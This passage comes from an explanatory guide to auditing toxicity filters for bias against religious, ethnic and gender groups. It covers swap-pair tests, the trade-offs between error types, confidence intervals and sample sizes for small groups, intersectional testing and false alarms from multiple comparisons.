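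With all three results, the developer can see what to fix. The filter that reacts to group words needs more harmless examples of Muslims travelling and Jews discussing money. The other filter cannot improve on the asymmetric pairs until it takes the group word into account. The filter that reacts to group words catches 36 more toxic comments about each group than the other, but wrongly removes 40 more harmless ones. If the developer has to choose now, the better filter depends on how serious each mistake is.

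Averaging the tests into one score would hide this choice. The auditor should also check that the filter labels the meaning-preserving pairs correctly, because a filter that wrongly flags both versions has a swap gap of zero. The test should use several words for each group, since a model may treat one word differently from the others. Czarnowska and colleagues, for instance, represent women by "woman", "female", "girl" or a set of names.

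### How many comments and pairs are enough?

Audit results are estimates, and their uncertainty is often larger than the gap the auditor wants to measure. If a filter flags 160 of 200 toxic comments, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 74% to 85%. The interval is 11% to 21% for the 30 changed decisions in 200 pairs, and 80% to 93% for the 88 correct asymmetric pairs.

Small groups are much harder to assess. If only 20 toxic comments mention Sikhs and the filter catches 16, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 58% to 92%, so the filter might protect Sikhs better than any other group or far worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 75%, an auditor needs about 1,100 toxic comments for each group. If a fifth of comments are toxic, the auditor must collect about 5,500 comments per group.

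Combining attributes makes the groups even smaller, but a model can treat each race and each gender equally on average and still treat Black women worse than everyone else. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on BBQ questions that combined race with gender or with social class. When a question didn't contain enough information, the models generally gave the correct answer, that they couldn't tell, which left few other answers for measuring differences between groups. Some models also answered repeated questions less consistently than others.

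Swap pairs can help with small groups because auditors can write as many as they need, and each pair compares two versions of the same sentence. But 200 pairs made from ten templates cover only ten different situations, so the results are less certain than they would be with 200 independent pairs. Pairs written by auditors also can't measure how often a filter makes mistakes on the comments people actually post.

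Comparing many groups creates false alarms. Ten groups make 45 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% significance level about two would look like real differences even if the filter treated every group identically. The largest gap will often involve a small group, because its rates vary most by chance. An auditor who finds such a gap should collect new comments about that group and test again before concluding that the filter is unfair to it. Finding no significant gap for a small group is equally inconclusive, so the report should give the number of comments and the interval alongside the rate.
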